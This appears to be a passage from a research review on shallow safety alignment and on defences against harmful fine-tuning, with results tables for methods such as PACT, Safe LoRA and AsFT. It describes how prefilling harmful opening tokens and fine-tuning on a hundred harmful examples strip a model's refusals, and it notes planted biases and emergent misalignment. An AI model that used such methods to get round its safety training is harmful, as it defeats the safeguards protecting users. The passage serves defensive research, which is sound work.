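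A chat model may open any answer differently from its base model, so the divergence curve alone doesn't show that the early difference is about refusal. Changing the first words gives better evidence. When Qi and colleagues made the base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. When they made the aligned Llama-2 start with five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of attacks succeeded, and with 40 tokens, 57.0% did.

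Harmful fine-tuning also changes the output distribution most at the first tokens. In the aligned Llama-2 model, six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples produced this pattern and raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. Suppose training minimises the expected harm of answers that the model itself generates. The gradient from position t is then the covariance, over the possible tokens there, between the expected harm of the finished answer and the slope of the token's log-probability. If the first words determine whether the answer is harmful, later tokens can't change the expected harm, so the covariance at their positions is zero.

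Young's proof shows only that later positions contribute no gradient, which doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that standard alignment methods can't produce deep alignment. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token can change later ones too. Some methods also train directly on complete harmful answers. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary DPO suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100, with an average score of 3.3. Ordering the training in stages raised the score to 9.0.

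Qi and colleagues deepened a model's alignment by training it on harmful answers that switch to refusals partway through. Attacks that supplied the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the model's win rate on a test of general usefulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Young's theory explains why such training works. Rewarding recovery after any harmful opening adds a constant to the log-odds of a recovery token, such as the first word of an apology. Adding 5 would raise the token's probability from 1% to 60%.

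Concentration in the first tokens results from particular training methods, and newer methods have produced other patterns. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data but is low on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before deciding, and the model's divergence from an unaligned counterpart peaks near the decision.

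Much of the divergence between two models' outputs is unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026) sorted the tokens on which two models diverged and put 29.0% in safety-critical classes. Those tokens accounted for 48.3% of the total divergence, so about half came from function words, stylistic tokens and others. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also found changes in style and structure across the vocabulary. But it compared the Llama-3.1 base model with the Llama-3 instruct model, so some of the divergence it found may reflect the difference between releases.

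### Penalties on output drift

A fine-tuning service can penalise changes in outputs instead of changes in weights. The basic version adds the KL divergence from the original model to the training loss. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes an argument about forgotten facts that also applies to safety. An update ukᵀ to one layer's weights changes that layer's output on another input k′ by u(k·k′). The size of the update doesn't depend on k′, so a weight penalty is the same for an update that changes the output on k′ and one of the same size that doesn't, whereas an output penalty measured on k′ distinguishes them.

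Qi and colleagues limit how much fine-tuning can change the model's token probabilities, most strictly for the first five tokens. Their method multiplies the gradient for each training token by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the model gives that token more probability than the aligned model did. After a tenfold increase in probability, the factor is about 0.02 for tokens two to five and 0.89 for tokens after the fifth. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama-2 was 4.6% with this method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. On GSM8K, the method lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4% and left Gemma's almost unchanged.

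Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared this method with Safe LoRA, AsFT and their own output penalty, PACT. PACT applies a KL penalty only to the 50 tokens whose probability on harmful prompts was raised most by alignment. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 10% harmful data. "Attacks" is the percentage of HarmBench requests that succeeded, and SST-2 is a film review classification task.

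| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Attacks | SST-2 accuracy | Attacks | AGNEWS accuracy | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 56.6 | 7.0 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 81.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Qi and colleagues' method | 56.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 | 44.5 | 92.6 | 95.0 | 91.1 | 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 | 48.0 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
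| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 92.8 | 20.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

PACT was much safer than AsFT at the same accuracy on AGNEWS and nearly the same accuracy on GSM8K. The ranking of the other methods varied. On Llama-3.1-8B, 95.0% of attacks succeeded with AsFT, compared with 87.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and 9.0% with Safe LoRA. But Safe LoRA's accuracy was 72.9%, slightly below the model's 73.4% before fine-tuning, which again suggests that Safe LoRA had removed most of the update.

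A plain KL penalty on outputs over the whole vocabulary was not enough by itself, as 73.0% of attacks still succeeded on AGNEWS, slightly more than with AsFT. Wang and colleagues then added the parts of PACT one at a time. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and giving the most important tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%. The rate fell most, to 10.5%, when they changed the reference by mixing in the aligned model's predictions with the user's prompt removed.

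The findings on shallow alignment explain why the reference matters. The plain penalty compares the models on the training data, including the harmful answers. The aligned model often continues a harmful answer once partway through it, so matching the model there preserves little safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves that if the original model matches the desired answers exactly, the loss of safety equals the expected KL divergence on the alignment prompts. Those prompts may be very different from the user's data.

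Besides limiting drift, PACT pushes the model towards the most important safety tokens, because its formula weights the aligned model's probabilities by each token's importance but leaves the fine-tuned model's unweighted. The penalty is therefore above zero even before training starts. This push may be why Llama-3.1-8B ended up safer than it began, with successful attacks falling from 9.5% to 0%.

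Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested a plain KL penalty on a different problem, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The penalty was quite effective against the wider misbehaviour, but it also made the model worse at learning a harmless arithmetic task that required unusual behaviour, because it penalizes every large change in outputs, good or bad. Mixing in carefully chosen ordinary training examples gave the best results overall.

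### What output comparisons miss

The result of comparing outputs depends on the prompts used. The digit classifiers that Lanzillotta and Hofmann studied had large regions of weight space in which the outputs on a fixed dataset hardly changed. In one network, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far in directions that hardly affected these outputs as in ordinary directions. Large changes in the weights can therefore go undetected on a test set.

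Some hidden changes do show up in a model's outputs on unrelated text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran fine-tuned models and their base models on ordinary web pages and counted which tokens' logits had risen most. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes and about code comments, the method picked out words related to both. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to only about a third of the biases. Multilingual text revealed further behaviours that depended on the language of the prompt.

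An average over prompts can hide rare failures. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.01 on one harmful prompt in a thousand and changes nothing else. The divergence on that prompt is 4.5, but the average is only 0.0045. A slight change of style that produces a divergence of 0.01 on every prompt would have a higher average. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) therefore also reports the 90th percentile of a harm score across prompts. With 5% harmful data, Safe LoRA and AsFT exceeded a harm threshold on almost the same share of prompts (36.1% and 36.3%), but the 90th percentile was 0.744 for Safe LoRA and 0.794 for AsFT.

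How tokens are weighted can change the sign of the cosine. Suppose there are four tokens: one that refuses, one that complies, and two that differ only in style. Alignment changes their logits by (2, −2, 4, −4), and harmful training changes them by (−2, 2, 4, −4). If all tokens count equally, the cosine is 0.6. If they are weighted by their probabilities, which are 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, the cosine is −0.85. Harmful training reversed alignment's effect on the choice between refusing and complying, but equal weighting hides this by giving the rare style tokens too much influence.

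Outputs also don't show where in the network a behaviour arises, or what the network represents without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The model's activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless responses, and the separation becomes clearer as the response gets longer. So a model's activations can strongly indicate that its answer is harmful while the model continues to write it.

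Two models with equal safety scores can also respond differently to more training. Huang and colleagues aligned models for different lengths of time, reversed the alignment until the scores were close to where they had started, and then aligned the models again. The models with more alignment training in the first stage relearned faster. Misaligned models that had been repaired also became misaligned again within a few steps. Huang and colleagues attribute this to traces left in the token probabilities. A full comparison of outputs might detect these traces even though a safety score does not. But no output comparison can distinguish the small network at (1, 1) from its copy at (3, 1/3), although the two train differently.

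### Weight directions as interventions

Weight directions can still be useful even if the angles between them aren't meaningful. A developer can add a weight difference to a model, as Ilharco and colleagues did to reduce toxic text, and judge the result by how the new model behaves. The edit is stored in the weights, so running the model takes no extra compute.

Developers can also intervene on the outputs. Kocher and colleagues describe logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model to bring out rare behaviours. It requires running both models for every token, and the text becomes incoherent if the exaggeration is too strong. Wang and colleagues tried a version that takes less compute, adding 5 to the logits of their 50 safety tokens in the Qwen2.5-7B base model. This reduced the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while boosting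 random tokens instead gave a rate of 35.0%.

That test used only harmful prompts, and the boosted tokens included "cannot", "I" and the comma. The model may have begun refusing everything or writing nonsense, and either would have lowered the rate. Edits to weights also need to be tested on harmless requests, to detect excessive refusal, and on ordinary text, to detect nonsense. A suitable control is the weight difference from a harmless fine-tuning run, scaled so that both edits cause the same KL divergence on ordinary prompts. Matching the edits by Euclidean length instead would make the control depend on the choice of coordinates.
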